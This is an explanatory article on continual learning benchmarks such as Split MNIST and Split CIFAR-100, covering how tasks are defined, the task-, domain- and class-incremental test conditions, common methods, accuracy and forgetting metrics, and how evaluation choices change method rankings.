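# Continual learning benchmarks such as Split MNIST: what they measure and how evaluation choices change the results

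## How Split MNIST and similar benchmarks are built and scored

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives in stages, with limited or no access to data from earlier stages. A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another usually loses most of its skill at the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning benchmarks measure this loss and let researchers compare methods for preventing it. Each consists of a sequence of tasks, rules about what the model may see at each stage, and a test of what it can still do afterwards. Split MNIST, the simplest of them and among the most used, divides a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

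The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a small network on sums containing a one (1 + 1, 1 + 2 and so on) and then on sums containing a two, and the second round of training erased what the network had learned in the first. In a second test, closer to a classic study of human memory, the network again forgot abruptly instead of gradually, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. Roger Ratcliff soon found the same in networks of several sizes and types. Much larger modern networks still have this problem. The overview *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes them as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn new skills without damaging old ones.

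The network forgets the first task because all tasks share one set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes the weights to reduce the error on the current data, so once the first task's data is gone, training no longer takes the rising error on that task into account. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, point out that a different set of weights, good for both tasks, may well exist nearby. Ordinary training on the second task does nothing to steer the weights towards it.

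### Cutting a dataset into tasks

MNIST, the dataset behind Split MNIST, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The standard division is 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, or roughly 6,000 and 1,000 per digit. Ordinary classification on MNIST is easy. In *Three types of incremental learning* (2022), van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias found that a small network trained on all ten digits together classifies about 98% of the test images correctly.

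Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, often in numerical order (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). In that order, the network first trains on about 12,000 images of zeros and ones. It then continues from the same weights on twos and threes, without access to the earlier images. Each digit appears in only one training task. After the last task, and often after every task, the experimenter tests the network on held-out images of all the digits so far. Some researchers instead assign digits to tasks at random. Van de Ven and his co-authors did this with a new assignment for each run.

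Zenke and colleagues introduced the five-task version to test their own method. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units for ten epochs (passes through the data) on each task, and ran the experiment ten times. Without protection against forgetting, average accuracy on the first two tasks had fallen to chance by the time the network had trained on all five. With their method, it dropped only slightly. The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) reprints an adapted version of their plot to illustrate catastrophic forgetting.

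In Permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, but each task has its own random shuffling of the 784 pixel positions, which is applied to every image in that task. The shuffled images look like noise to a person, but they are no harder for a fully connected network to learn than normal digits, because its architecture doesn't use information about which pixels are next to each other.

Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) devised Permuted MNIST in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, using just two tasks, an old pixel shuffling and a new one. They likened it to learning Italian after Spanish, where the grammar carries over and only the words change. A network might similarly keep its knowledge of pen strokes and relearn only which pixels make them up, but this apparently didn't happen. The first-layer weights of their best network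 hardly changed between the end of the old task and the start of the new one, which suggested to them that the upper layers had adapted to a more or less arbitrary scrambling of the input. Permuted MNIST tests whether a network can hold several unrelated mappings at once, but it is a weaker test of the reuse of knowledge that motivated it.

Later studies used longer sequences of tasks. Zenke's group ran ten permutations. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, ran twenty with 1,000 images each and showed the network each image only once, reasoning that people seldom see the same example twice. On a related benchmark that rotates the digits instead of shuffling their pixels, training longer on each task made a network with no protection against forgetting lose more of what it had learned on the others. Its final average accuracy was 53% with one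 pass per task, 49% with two and 43% with five. The same network trained on a shuffled mixture of all the tasks improved from 83% to 89% over that range.

The usual source of colour photographs is CIFAR-100, which has 100 object classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images at 32 by 32 pixels. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, found no agreed way to evaluate a classifier whose classes arrive over time, so they proposed one. They put the 100 classes into a random order, trained the classifier on them in batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, and tested it after every batch on all classes so far. They repeated each run with ten different class orders.

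"Split CIFAR-100" now covers several benchmarks that share a name:

- Van de Ven and colleagues use ten tasks of ten classes.
- Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use twenty tasks of five.
- *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) uses five tasks of twenty.
- Zenke and colleagues start with the whole of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative, and follow it with five ten-class slices of CIFAR-100.

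Scores from these versions are not comparable, since each asks the model to survive a different number of updates.

Split MNIST is nearly a decade old and tiny by current standards, yet new papers keep using it. *UCLIR* (November 2026) evaluates a method for learning without labels on the five-task version, and *Generative Replay for Equilibrium Propagation* (October 2026) uses the same five tasks to study forgetting in energy-based Hopfield networks. One reason is that experiments run quickly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's MNIST runs took between 11 seconds and three minutes on an ordinary processor. The small size also makes exact calculation possible. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues cut the benchmark to two tasks and the network to 64 units per layer so that they could compute in full a matrix that researchers normally have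 to approximate.

The setup varies even among papers from the same year. *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors* (2026) uses 1,000 training images per task, about a twelfth of those available. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) keeps the model's weights frozen, adds only five stored example images per digit, and tests on 2,000 images instead of the full 10,000. A reader can be fairly sure that "Split MNIST" means five tasks with two digits each, but the other details vary between papers.

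### What the model has to answer

The same sequence of tasks can be tested in different ways. Van de Ven and his co-authors distinguish three test conditions by whether the model is told which task a test image comes from and, if not, whether it must work that out. For an image of a 3 from the second task of Split MNIST, the model may be told that the image comes from the second task, it may have to classify the image without being told the task or needing to identify it, or it may have to identify the task as well.

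| Condition | What the model must answer | Possible answers | Accuracy of blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental learning | This is a 2 or a 3. Which? | 2 | 50% |
| Domain-incremental learning | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | 2 | 50% |
| Class-incremental learning | Which of the ten digits is this? | 10 | 10% |

Let x be the image, c the task and y the label within the task. In task-incremental learning, the model learns a function from x and c to y. In domain-incremental learning it learns a function from x alone to y, and in class-incremental learning a function from x to both c and y. Domain-incremental learning is the least natural of the three for Split MNIST. When the digits are paired in counting order, y only indicates whether a digit is even or odd, so 0 and 2 count as the same class, whereas in class-incremental learning they are different classes.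 Permuted MNIST suits domain-incremental learning better because every task has the same ten answers. Van de Ven and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had largely dropped Permuted MNIST as too artificial, though it still appears alongside Split MNIST in 2026 papers.

Some papers use the older terms "multi-head" for testing with the task given and "single-head" for testing without it. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, argued that the single-head test is more practical, pointing out that if every task contained only one class, telling the model the task would reveal the answer.

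The "heads" are output layers. A classifier's last layer has one unit per possible answer, each unit produces a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(o) = exp(z_o) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_o is the score of answer o, and the sum runs over the active units. In a task-incremental network each task has its own pair of units, and only the current task's pair is active. While such a network learns to tell 8 from 9, the weights of the other digits' units do not change, although the shared layers underneath still do. In a class-incremental network all ten units are usually active, so raising the probability of 8 lowers the probability of every other digit. In the fifth task the right answer is always 8 or 9, so every training image pushes the scores for 0 to 7 further down. De Haan and colleagues show for two tasks that the learning signal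 from a new image splits into a part that teaches the new classes and a part that suppresses the old ones, and that the second part exists only because the classes share an output layer.

Zenke's group designed around this effect by giving each task its own pair of output units, to avoid what they called "crosstalk between digits at the readout layer". Split MNIST therefore began as a task-incremental benchmark, the easiest of the three versions, and later researchers made it harder by removing the task label. The three versions differ enough to change how methods rank.

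The conditions restrict the information available to the model during testing but not during training, when most experiments signal where one task ends and the next begins. Under the class-incremental condition, the experimenter can activate all ten output units from the start or only those for digits already seen. Van de Ven and his co-authors tried both and found little difference.

### The methods under comparison

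Papers in this field test a recurring cast of methods, most of which work by protecting weights, protecting outputs or keeping some old data.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. It judges importance at the end of each task, from how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. Synaptic intelligence (SI), the method of Zenke's group, applies the same kind of penalty but keeps a running tally during training of how much each weight's movement reduced the error. Leaving aside details of bookkeeping, both train the network to minimise

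error on the current task + λ · Σ_i importance_i · (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

where θ_i is a weight, θ_i,old is its value when an earlier task ended, and λ is a strength that the experimenter has to choose. A small λ permits forgetting and a large one hinders new learning.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) preserves the network's outputs rather than its weights. It records the old network's outputs on the new task's images, then trains the new network to reproduce them while learning the new labels. Training one network to imitate another's outputs is called distillation.

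Experience replay stores a limited number of earlier examples in a memory buffer and mixes them into training on the current task. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) also keeps a buffer, but if the next training step would raise the error on stored examples, it removes the part of the step that would do so. A-GEM needs less computation than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory, which imposes a separate constraint for each earlier task. Rebuffi et al.'s iCaRL combines a buffer with distillation and assigns each image to the class whose stored examples have the closest average features in the network. Generative replay trains a second network to imitate the earlier data and replays those imitations instead of stored images.

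Buffer size is as much a part of the benchmark's rules as of the method. Van de Ven and colleagues allow 100 stored images per digit, which comes to 1,000 of the 60,000 training images by the end. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) uses 40 per task for one of its replay methods.

### The accuracy matrix

Nearly all the scores come from one table, which records the model's test accuracy on each task after each stage of training. Let R(i, j) be the test accuracy on task j after training on task i, and let T be the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato put the table in this form and complained that most earlier work reported only average performance.

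The accuracy at stage i is the mean of row i over the tasks seen so far:

A(i) = [R(i, 1) + R(i, 2) + … + R(i, i)] / i

Final average accuracy is A(T), the mean of the last row. It describes the model at the end and ignores the route there. Average incremental accuracy, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced for cases where a single number is preferable to a curve, is the mean of A(1), A(2), …, A(T). (They compute each stage's accuracy over all classes so far, which gives the same result when the tasks have equally large test sets.)

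Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal. For each task except the last, take the accuracy at the end minus the accuracy just after learning that task, and average:

BWT = [Σ_{j<T} (R(T, j) − R(j, j))] / (T − 1)

Backward transfer is negative if later training lowers accuracy on earlier tasks, and positive if later training improves it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, for example, had a positive backward transfer of +0.05 on rotated digits after a single pass through the data.

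Forgetting, as Chaudhry and colleagues define it, starts from the best accuracy that the model ever had on a task, and not from its accuracy just after learning it:

F = [Σ_{j<T} (max_{i<T} R(i, j) − R(T, j))] / (T − 1)

If a task's accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, and 0.5 over four stages, forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the drop from its peak to its final value. Backward transfer is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. It uses only the first and last values, so it leaves out the early gain and part of the later loss. If accuracy on a task never rises after the model learns it, the two measures differ only in sign.

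Papers do not all give backward transfer the same sign. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which reverses the subtraction above, so lower is better. Forward transfer is even harder to compare across papers, because the name covers two different measurements. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as the accuracy on a task before any training on it, minus that of a randomly initialised network. The survey *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) defines it as the accuracy just after learning the task, minus that of a separate model trained on the task alone.

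A method can also fail to learn new tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues call this intransigence and measure it as the accuracy gap on the newest task between the continual learner and a reference model trained jointly on all the data so far. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that methods with higher final accuracy generally forgot less, while plain training with no protection against forgetting had the lowest intransigence.

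### A worked example: the floor near 20%

Suppose a learner does class-incremental Split MNIST with no protection at all. After each task it scores 99% on the two digits it has just seen and 0% on every earlier one. This is close to what happens in practice. When Rebuffi and colleagues examined the mistakes of an unprotected network on CIFAR-100, every label it predicted came from the most recent batch of classes. The accuracy matrix looks like this, in per cent:

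| After training on | 0/1 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 6/7 | 8/9 | Stage accuracy A(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 99 | – | – | – | – | 99 |
| Task 2 | 0 | 99 | – | – | – | 49.5 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 0 | 99 | – | – | 33 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | – | 24.75 |
| Task 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 19.8 |

For this total failure, final average accuracy is 99 / 5 = 19.8%, while average incremental accuracy, the mean of the right-hand column, is 45.2%. Forgetting is 99 points and backward transfer is −99.

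Naive sequential training on Split MNIST scores about 20% when the model must choose among all ten digits, which is what it would get by classifying only the last of the five digit pairs correctly. Van de Ven and colleagues report 19.89%, averaged over 20 runs, and de Haan and colleagues report 19.3% with a smaller network and a different optimiser. If accuracy on the first four pairs is zero, these figures imply 99.5% and 96.5% accuracy on the last pair. A score of 20% is twice what random guessing among ten digits would give, but it still means that the model has kept nothing usable from the first four tasks.

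The floor depends on the number of tasks. With T tasks and 99% on the current one, final average accuracy is 99 / T. Average incremental accuracy is that figure multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, so it falls more slowly:

| Number of tasks | Final average accuracy | Average incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% | 74.3% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 29.0% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 17.8% |

An average incremental accuracy of 74% on a two-stage benchmark can therefore come from a model that retains nothing from the first stage. On ten-task Split CIFAR-100, where even the newest classes are hard to tell apart, van de Ven's group trained a network with no protection against forgetting. Its final accuracy across all 100 classes was 7.71%, which is consistent with about 77% on the last ten classes and 0% on the other ninety.

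Unprotected networks score higher in the domain-incremental and task-incremental conditions, because a network that has forgotten a task can still guess between two answers. A learner with 99% on the last task and 50% on the other four would average 59.8%, and van de Ven's group measured 60.13% for domain-incremental Split MNIST. Task-incremental results vary much more. The same group's unprotected network scored 84.32%, de Haan's scored 98.1%, and Zenke's had fallen to guessing on its first two tasks. With separate output units, how much an unprotected network forgets evidently depends on its size, its optimiser and the length of training. A gain over naive training therefore means something different in each of these three experiments, and de Haan's left almost no room for improvement.

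A learner that masters 0 and 1 but never learns another digit has an accuracy matrix with 99 all the way down the first column and 0 everywhere else. Its stage accuracies are 99, 49.5, 33, 24.75 and 19.8, so both its accuracy scores are identical to those of the learner that forgets everything. But its forgetting and backward transfer are both zero, which would put it at the top of a table sorted by either. In a milder case from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results, giving each rotated-digit task its own small network produced a backward transfer of exactly zero and a final average accuracy of 56%, against 86% for their method. A low forgetting score is therefore evidence in a method's favour only when read alongside an accuracy score.

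The two accuracy scores can also give opposite rankings of two methods. For example, if one method's stage accuracies are 99, 95, 85, 70 and 50%, and another's are 90, 80, 70, 62 and 55%, the first has higher average incremental accuracy (79.8% to 71.4%), but the second has higher final average accuracy (55% to 50%). The first method's advantage comes entirely from the earlier stages, when there was less to forget, and its accuracy is falling faster when the benchmark ends. Someone who needs a usable model at every stage might still prefer it, but the second looks like the safer choice if the sequence continues past the fifth task.

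## Experiments that change what the model is told and when it is tested

A network with no protection against forgetting scores very differently on the same five pairs of digits depending on the question it has to answer. Methods that add protection also lose accuracy as the question gets harder, but some lose far more than others, so the choice of test can change which method looks best. Several groups have measured this by keeping the data, network and methods fixed while changing the test condition, when they test, or which part of the network they test.

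### One sequence of tasks, three results

Van de Ven and colleagues ran twelve methods on Split MNIST, each under every condition it could handle. Nearly all used the same network, with two hidden layers of 400 units. Training lasted 2,000 iterations (weight updates) per task on batches of 128 images, or about 21 passes through each task's data. They ran every experiment with 20 seeds, which fix a run's random choices, including which digits go in which task. The table gives the final average accuracy, in per cent, for a selection of the methods.

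| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| SI | 99.20 | 66.94 | 21.20 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 |
| A-GEM | 98.54 | 87.67 | 65.10 |
| Experience replay | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| Generative replay | 99.50 | 95.57 | 90.35 |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |

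When the model was given the task label, EWC scored slightly above experience replay and almost 15 points above a network with no protection against forgetting. EWC's lead over the unprotected network shrank to three points without the label, and to less than one point when the model had to identify the digit. These two smaller leads could be due to chance, given the variation between runs. Between the easiest condition and the hardest, experience replay's score fell by 10 points and EWC's fell by 78.

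The three columns differ slightly in training as well as in the question asked at test time. The task-incremental networks trained with only the current task's pair of output units, while the others trained with all of theirs. Part of the drop from left to right could therefore come from this difference in training, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

The group repeated the comparison on its ten-task Split CIFAR-100, with ten runs per experiment:

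| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Generative replay | 71.40 | 20.52 | 9.67 |
| Experience replay | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Joint training | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

EWC behaved on Split CIFAR-100 as it had on Split MNIST. Generative replay beat experience replay in every condition of Split MNIST, yet it scored 9.67% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, two points above a network with no protection against forgetting. Its generator has to imitate the old images, which is much harder for colour photographs than for digits. A variant that replays the network's internal features instead of whole images reached 25.81%. LwF was barely better than EWC on class-incremental Split MNIST but three times as accurate on class-incremental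 Split CIFAR-100. So even when the test condition is the same, results on Split MNIST are a poor guide to which methods will work on photographs.

Two features of the second experiment affect how far its results generalize. First, the group had trained the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, on CIFAR-10 beforehand and then frozen them, so a large part of the network could not forget anything. Second, joint training did better at choosing among 100 classes than at the domain-incremental version, which has only ten answers. The domain-incremental version is probably harder because it puts unrelated classes under one label, such as the third class of every task.

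### Why weight penalties fail when the model must name the class

Suppose that a network learns 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, with EWC protecting the weights.

1. In the first task, any feature that separates 0 from 1 will do. Whether there is ink in the middle of the image would be enough.
2. When the task ends, EWC records which weights mattered for that distinction.
3. In the second task, the network sees only 2s and 3s. The penalty holds the recorded weights roughly in place while the others adapt. If all goes well, the network can now separate 2 from 3 and can still separate 0 from 1.
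4. At test time a 1 arrives and all the output units compete. To answer correctly, the network must give 1 a higher score than 2.

Training did not prepare the network for the last step, because no batch contained both 1s and 2s. During the second task the score for 2 had to rise, and the data contained no 1s from which to learn that it should stay low for them. The network may not have a feature that separates a 1 from a 3, since both have ink in the middle. The shared softmax also pushed the scores for 0 and 1 down throughout the second task.

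A network could therefore remember everything it learned about 0 and 1 and still fail. Van de Ven's group offer this as a hypothesis about penalty methods in general, whether they protect weights or outputs. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) proves that such penalties do not ensure that a network can separate classes from different tasks. It suggests that poorly chosen features may contribute to the problem as much as forgetting does, and notes that supplying the task label at test time avoids the problem.

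In principle, a penalty could supply the missing information. If it recorded the exact error on the first task for every possible setting of the weights, then minimising the sum of that error and the error on the second task would be equivalent to training on both tasks together. EWC and SI record just one importance value per weight, and these values are accurate only near the old solution. The failure in the table therefore comes from the approximations that are practical to compute.

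Replay avoids the problem by putting old and new digits in the same batch. Van de Ven's group also tested another way to avoid it, a generative classifier, which learns a separate model of each digit and assigns a test image to the digit whose model fits it best. It compares digits only when it classifies a test image, and it scored 93.82%. iCaRL, which also classifies by comparison, scored 92.49%.

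### Test conditions that hide the failure

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, had already reported a similar collapse and blamed it on the way researchers designed their experiments. They proposed five conditions that a test should meet, or whose absence its designers should state openly:

- Later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause confident mistakes.
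- All tasks share the same output units.
- The model does not receive the task label at test time.
- The model cannot retrain freely on old tasks.
- There are more than two tasks.

Their running example is a Mars rover that moves from one kind of terrain to another. It drives the same motors everywhere, nobody tells it which terrain it is on, and it cannot practise on rock after it has left the rock behind. They accept that some applications justify dropping a condition. Permuted MNIST violates the first condition, because an image with newly shuffled pixels looks unlike anything the network has seen, so the network's predictions are uncertain instead of confidently wrong. Class-incremental Split MNIST is the simplest benchmark that meets all five conditions, and they recommend it as a first test.

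They then used it to compare EWC, a form of generative replay, and variational continual learning (VCL), which learns a probability distribution over the weights and penalises departures from it. Only generative replay was close to perfect. EWC and VCL classified only the most recent pair of digits correctly. Adding 40 stored examples per task made VCL look much better, but a control that kept the examples and threw away what the penalty had accumulated showed that the gain came entirely from the examples.

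Farquhar and Gal next relaxed the conditions one at a time. With separate output units for each task, every method succeeded. In another version, they trained the networks exactly as in the hard test, with ten shared outputs, but blanked out the eight wrong-task outputs during testing. Again every method succeeded. Because only the testing changed, this experiment separates its effect from that of training, which the comparison by van de Ven's group could not do. EWC's network could still tell 0 from 1, but not whether an image belonged to that pair.

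Other changes made less difference. EWC and VCL still did poorly when the model went through the tasks several times. Stopping after two tasks would have made VCL with stored examples look as good as generative replay, although it fell behind later. Replacing digits with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, lowered some scores and left the ranking unchanged. The researchers concluded that harder datasets are no substitute for better-designed tests. However, generative replay collapsed on the photographs in Split CIFAR-100, and it would still have looked like a good choice in a better-designed test on digits.

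*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed that researchers were using three versions of Split MNIST. Zenke's group and several others used the task-incremental version, Farquhar and Gal the class-incremental one, and a further paper the domain-incremental one. Permuted MNIST varied in the same way, and there was no coherent comparison of the resulting scores. Hsu's group ran all three versions of Split MNIST with one network, using ten runs each and four training passes per task. EWC scored 97.70% on the task-incremental version, 58.85% on the domain-incremental one and 19.80% on the class-incremental one. Van de Ven's group published similar figures four years later with much longer training, so the drop in accuracy does not depend on one laboratory's setup.

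In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) warned that two studies can use exactly the same sequence of tasks and still have results that are not comparable. They cited contradictory reports about EWC as a symptom, since it did well in its original paper and in Zenke's but failed dramatically in two others.

The problem persisted after these papers. Shanahan, Kaplanis and Mitrović (2021), in *Encoders and Ensembles for Task-Free Continual Learning*, complained that the term "split MNIST" "has been used by different authors to designate different protocols". Some earlier work used the full training set and some used a small part of it, so they had to run both versions to compare their method with earlier ones. Their method scored 91.0% with the full set and 83.5% with the small part, with ten possible answers in both. The name "Split MNIST" therefore leaves out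 the amount of training data as well as the test condition, which is the most important missing detail.

### Task identification as a separate problem

Farquhar and Gal's blanked-out outputs suggest that a class-incremental score combines two abilities. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, expressed this as an equation. For an image x and class j of task k,

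P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x)

The first factor is within-task prediction, which a task-incremental test measures, and the second is task identification. The equation is the product rule of probability, and it assumes that no image belongs to two classes or two tasks.

Kim's group work with cross-entropy, the usual training error. For a single image, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum,

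class-incremental error = within-task error + task-identification error

Neither term can be negative, so their sum is small exactly when both are small. In this sense, good within-task prediction and good task identification are together necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental performance.

The results for EWC fit this description. Its class-incremental network had a total accuracy of 20.64%. If that network separated the digits of a pair with about 99% accuracy, as the task-incremental network did, then it picked the right pair only about 21% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five pairs. The same calculation for experience replay gives about 90%. These are rough estimates, because the class-incremental and task-incremental accuracies come from networks with different output layers.

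A further theorem connects task identification with out-of-distribution detection, the ability to recognise that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Each task has a detector that estimates the probability that an image belongs to it, and each estimate is divided by the sum of all of them. If the detectors are good, the result is a good guess at the task, but small errors add up as the number of tasks grows. If every detector assigns 99% to the right verdict, the correct task gets 0.99 / (0.99 + 4 × 0.01), or 96%, when there are five tasks, and 84% when there are twenty.

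Kim's group state that their theorems concern a finished model and not the process of training it, so they don't explain how a network that sees one task at a time could learn to identify tasks. The theorems also don't require a separate component for identifying tasks. Any classifier with ten outputs implies a probability for each task, which is the sum of its probabilities for that task's two digits. Nor do the theorems separate forgetting from poor task identification, since a network may identify tasks badly because it has forgotten what the old images looked like. Finally, they concern cross-entropy, which is related to accuracy, but the two don't always change together.

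The decomposition has nevertheless been useful for designing methods. Kim's group combined strong out-of-distribution detectors with existing techniques that forget almost nothing because they give each task its own part of the network. These combinations performed much better than the earlier methods the group tested. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) later argued in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that an ordinary detector fails to use available information, because a continual learner often has stored examples of the other tasks and can compare against them directly. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) objects that building a separate model for each task with traditional detectors leaves the tasks isolated from one another.

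### When every method scores 99%

When the model was told which task each test image came from, the ten methods that van de Ven's group could test on Split MNIST scored between 98.54% and 99.61%, and joint training scored 99.67%. The best and worst of the ten methods differed by about one point, or roughly 100 of the 10,000 test images.

EWC, SI and two other methods scored between 99.06% and 99.20%, with standard errors of 0.10 to 0.15 points, so the differences among them are noise. The one-point gap between the two extremes, LwF and A-GEM, is real, since the uncertainty on each score was a tenth of a point or less. But it is too small to matter in practice, and the ranking is misleading for harder conditions. A-GEM came last when the model was given the task, but it beat LwF by 43 points in the class-incremental test.

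Scores on Split MNIST saturate in this condition because the network only has to choose between two known digits, and later training can disturb only the shared layers. Farquhar and Gal also found that all the methods they tested looked similarly good. In this version of the benchmark, a score of 99% is evidence of little more than that a method avoids the worst kind of forgetting.

Task labels can be realistic. Van de Ven's group give the example of someone learning several sports, who always knows which one is being played. They think the usual comparison is too easy, because training a small separate network for each task scored 99.57% on Split MNIST, more than most of the methods designed for continual learning. Experiments still need to test whether knowledge from one task helps with another, and Split MNIST is badly suited to this because scores are already so close to 100%. Split CIFAR-100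 leaves more room for improvement, as the methods scored between 69.86% and 79.14% when given the task.

### Accuracy during training

All the scores so far come from tests at the end of a task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested their networks after every weight update. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply at the start of each new task and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. Standard evaluation had missed it because networks were tested only once the recovery was under way or complete.

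To measure it, they recorded the lowest accuracy that each old task reached at any point after the network had learned it, and averaged these minima over the old tasks. The experiment used class-incremental Split MNIST, experience replay with 2,000 stored images, and about 500 iterations per task. The result depended on how often they tested:

| Interval between tests | Average minimum accuracy |
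|---|---|
| 1 iteration | 73.0% |
| 10 iterations | 77.4% |
| 100 iterations | 91.3% |
| 1,000 iterations | 91.3% |

The same model with the same training thus has a worst-case accuracy of 73% or 91%, depending on the testing schedule. On the harder CIFAR-10 data, split into five tasks, the average minimum accuracy was 0.0%, so accuracy on each earlier task fell to zero at some point.

Measurement noise matters with very small test sets, but it cannot account for the 18-point difference in the table. The lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low, so De Lange's group checked the effect by varying the number of test images per task. The minimum was 69.4% with 100 images, 73.0% with 1,000 and 72.3% with the full test set.

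Their explanation rests on the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each weight's change during training. When a new task begins, the network already handles its stored examples well, so their gradient is close to zero. The new data produces a large gradient, so the first updates are almost entirely for the new task. These updates damage the old skills, which raises the error on the stored examples and increases their gradient. Replay therefore preserves old knowledge at least partly by making the network relearn what it has just lost.

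The same reasoning applies to the penalty methods. EWC and SI penalise movement away from the old weights, and LwF penalises differences from the old network's outputs, so all three penalties are zero at the first update. As expected, De Lange's group found the gap for all three methods on task-incremental Split MNIST, where final scores are nearly perfect. Surprisingly, gradient episodic memory, which is designed to block harmful updates, had a larger gap than plain replay. The group left the reason open.

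The size of the gap also depends on how different the tasks are. De Lange et al. trained on three sets of rotated digits and increased the rotation between them from 10 to 80 degrees. Final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell by 25 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, tested whether better replay could close the gap. They used perfect replay, continuing to train one network at each stage on all the data received so far. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task arrived, so the gap doesn't come from having too few stored examples. They concluded that researchers need to change both the error that the network minimises and how it moves from its old weights to its new ones. Other work suggests that there is usually a low-error path between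 the old and new weights. Hess and colleagues' first attempt to follow such a path, which combined replay with the update-blocking rule of gradient episodic memory, brought no clear and consistent benefit.

The stability gap also doesn't require new classes or a new kind of data. *Chunking* (2023) randomly divides a dataset into pieces with the same mixture of classes and trains on them in turn. In all but one of its experiments, test accuracy dropped suddenly at the start of a new piece. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the gap in systems that learn by trial and error, even when they train on all tasks so far. According to *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025), researchers have also observed it in large language models.

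The temporary drop in accuracy only wastes some computation if the model is used after training ends, because then only its final accuracy matters. But if the model has to answer questions while it learns, its minimum accuracy may matter more than its average, and most published benchmark tables do not include the minimum.

### What the internal features still contain

Output accuracy can also overstate how much information a network has lost. If training on a new task only shuffled the order of the features that feed into an old task's output units, the old outputs would become useless, but no information would be lost and retraining the last layer would restore the original accuracy. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, therefore measured forgetting with linear probes. They froze the network, trained a new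 linear classifier on its features using the old task's data, and used that classifier's test accuracy to measure how much information about the old task the features still held.

On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, their networks classified about 82% of the first task's test images correctly just after learning it. After all ten tasks, the figures for the first task were:

| Method | Output accuracy | Linear probe accuracy |
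|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Experience replay (larger buffer) | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Replay was 40 points better than no protection in output accuracy, but only 11 points better in probe accuracy. Making the unprotected network four times as wide left its output accuracy almost the same (21.2%) but raised its probe accuracy to 70.5%. Davari's group concluded that forgetting in the features is much less catastrophic than the usual scores suggest.

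These experiments cover only the task-incremental condition, as the group acknowledges. A probe also needs labelled data from the old task, which a continual learner by definition does not have in full. The probe's score measures what someone could recover with that data, but a model in use has only its current outputs.

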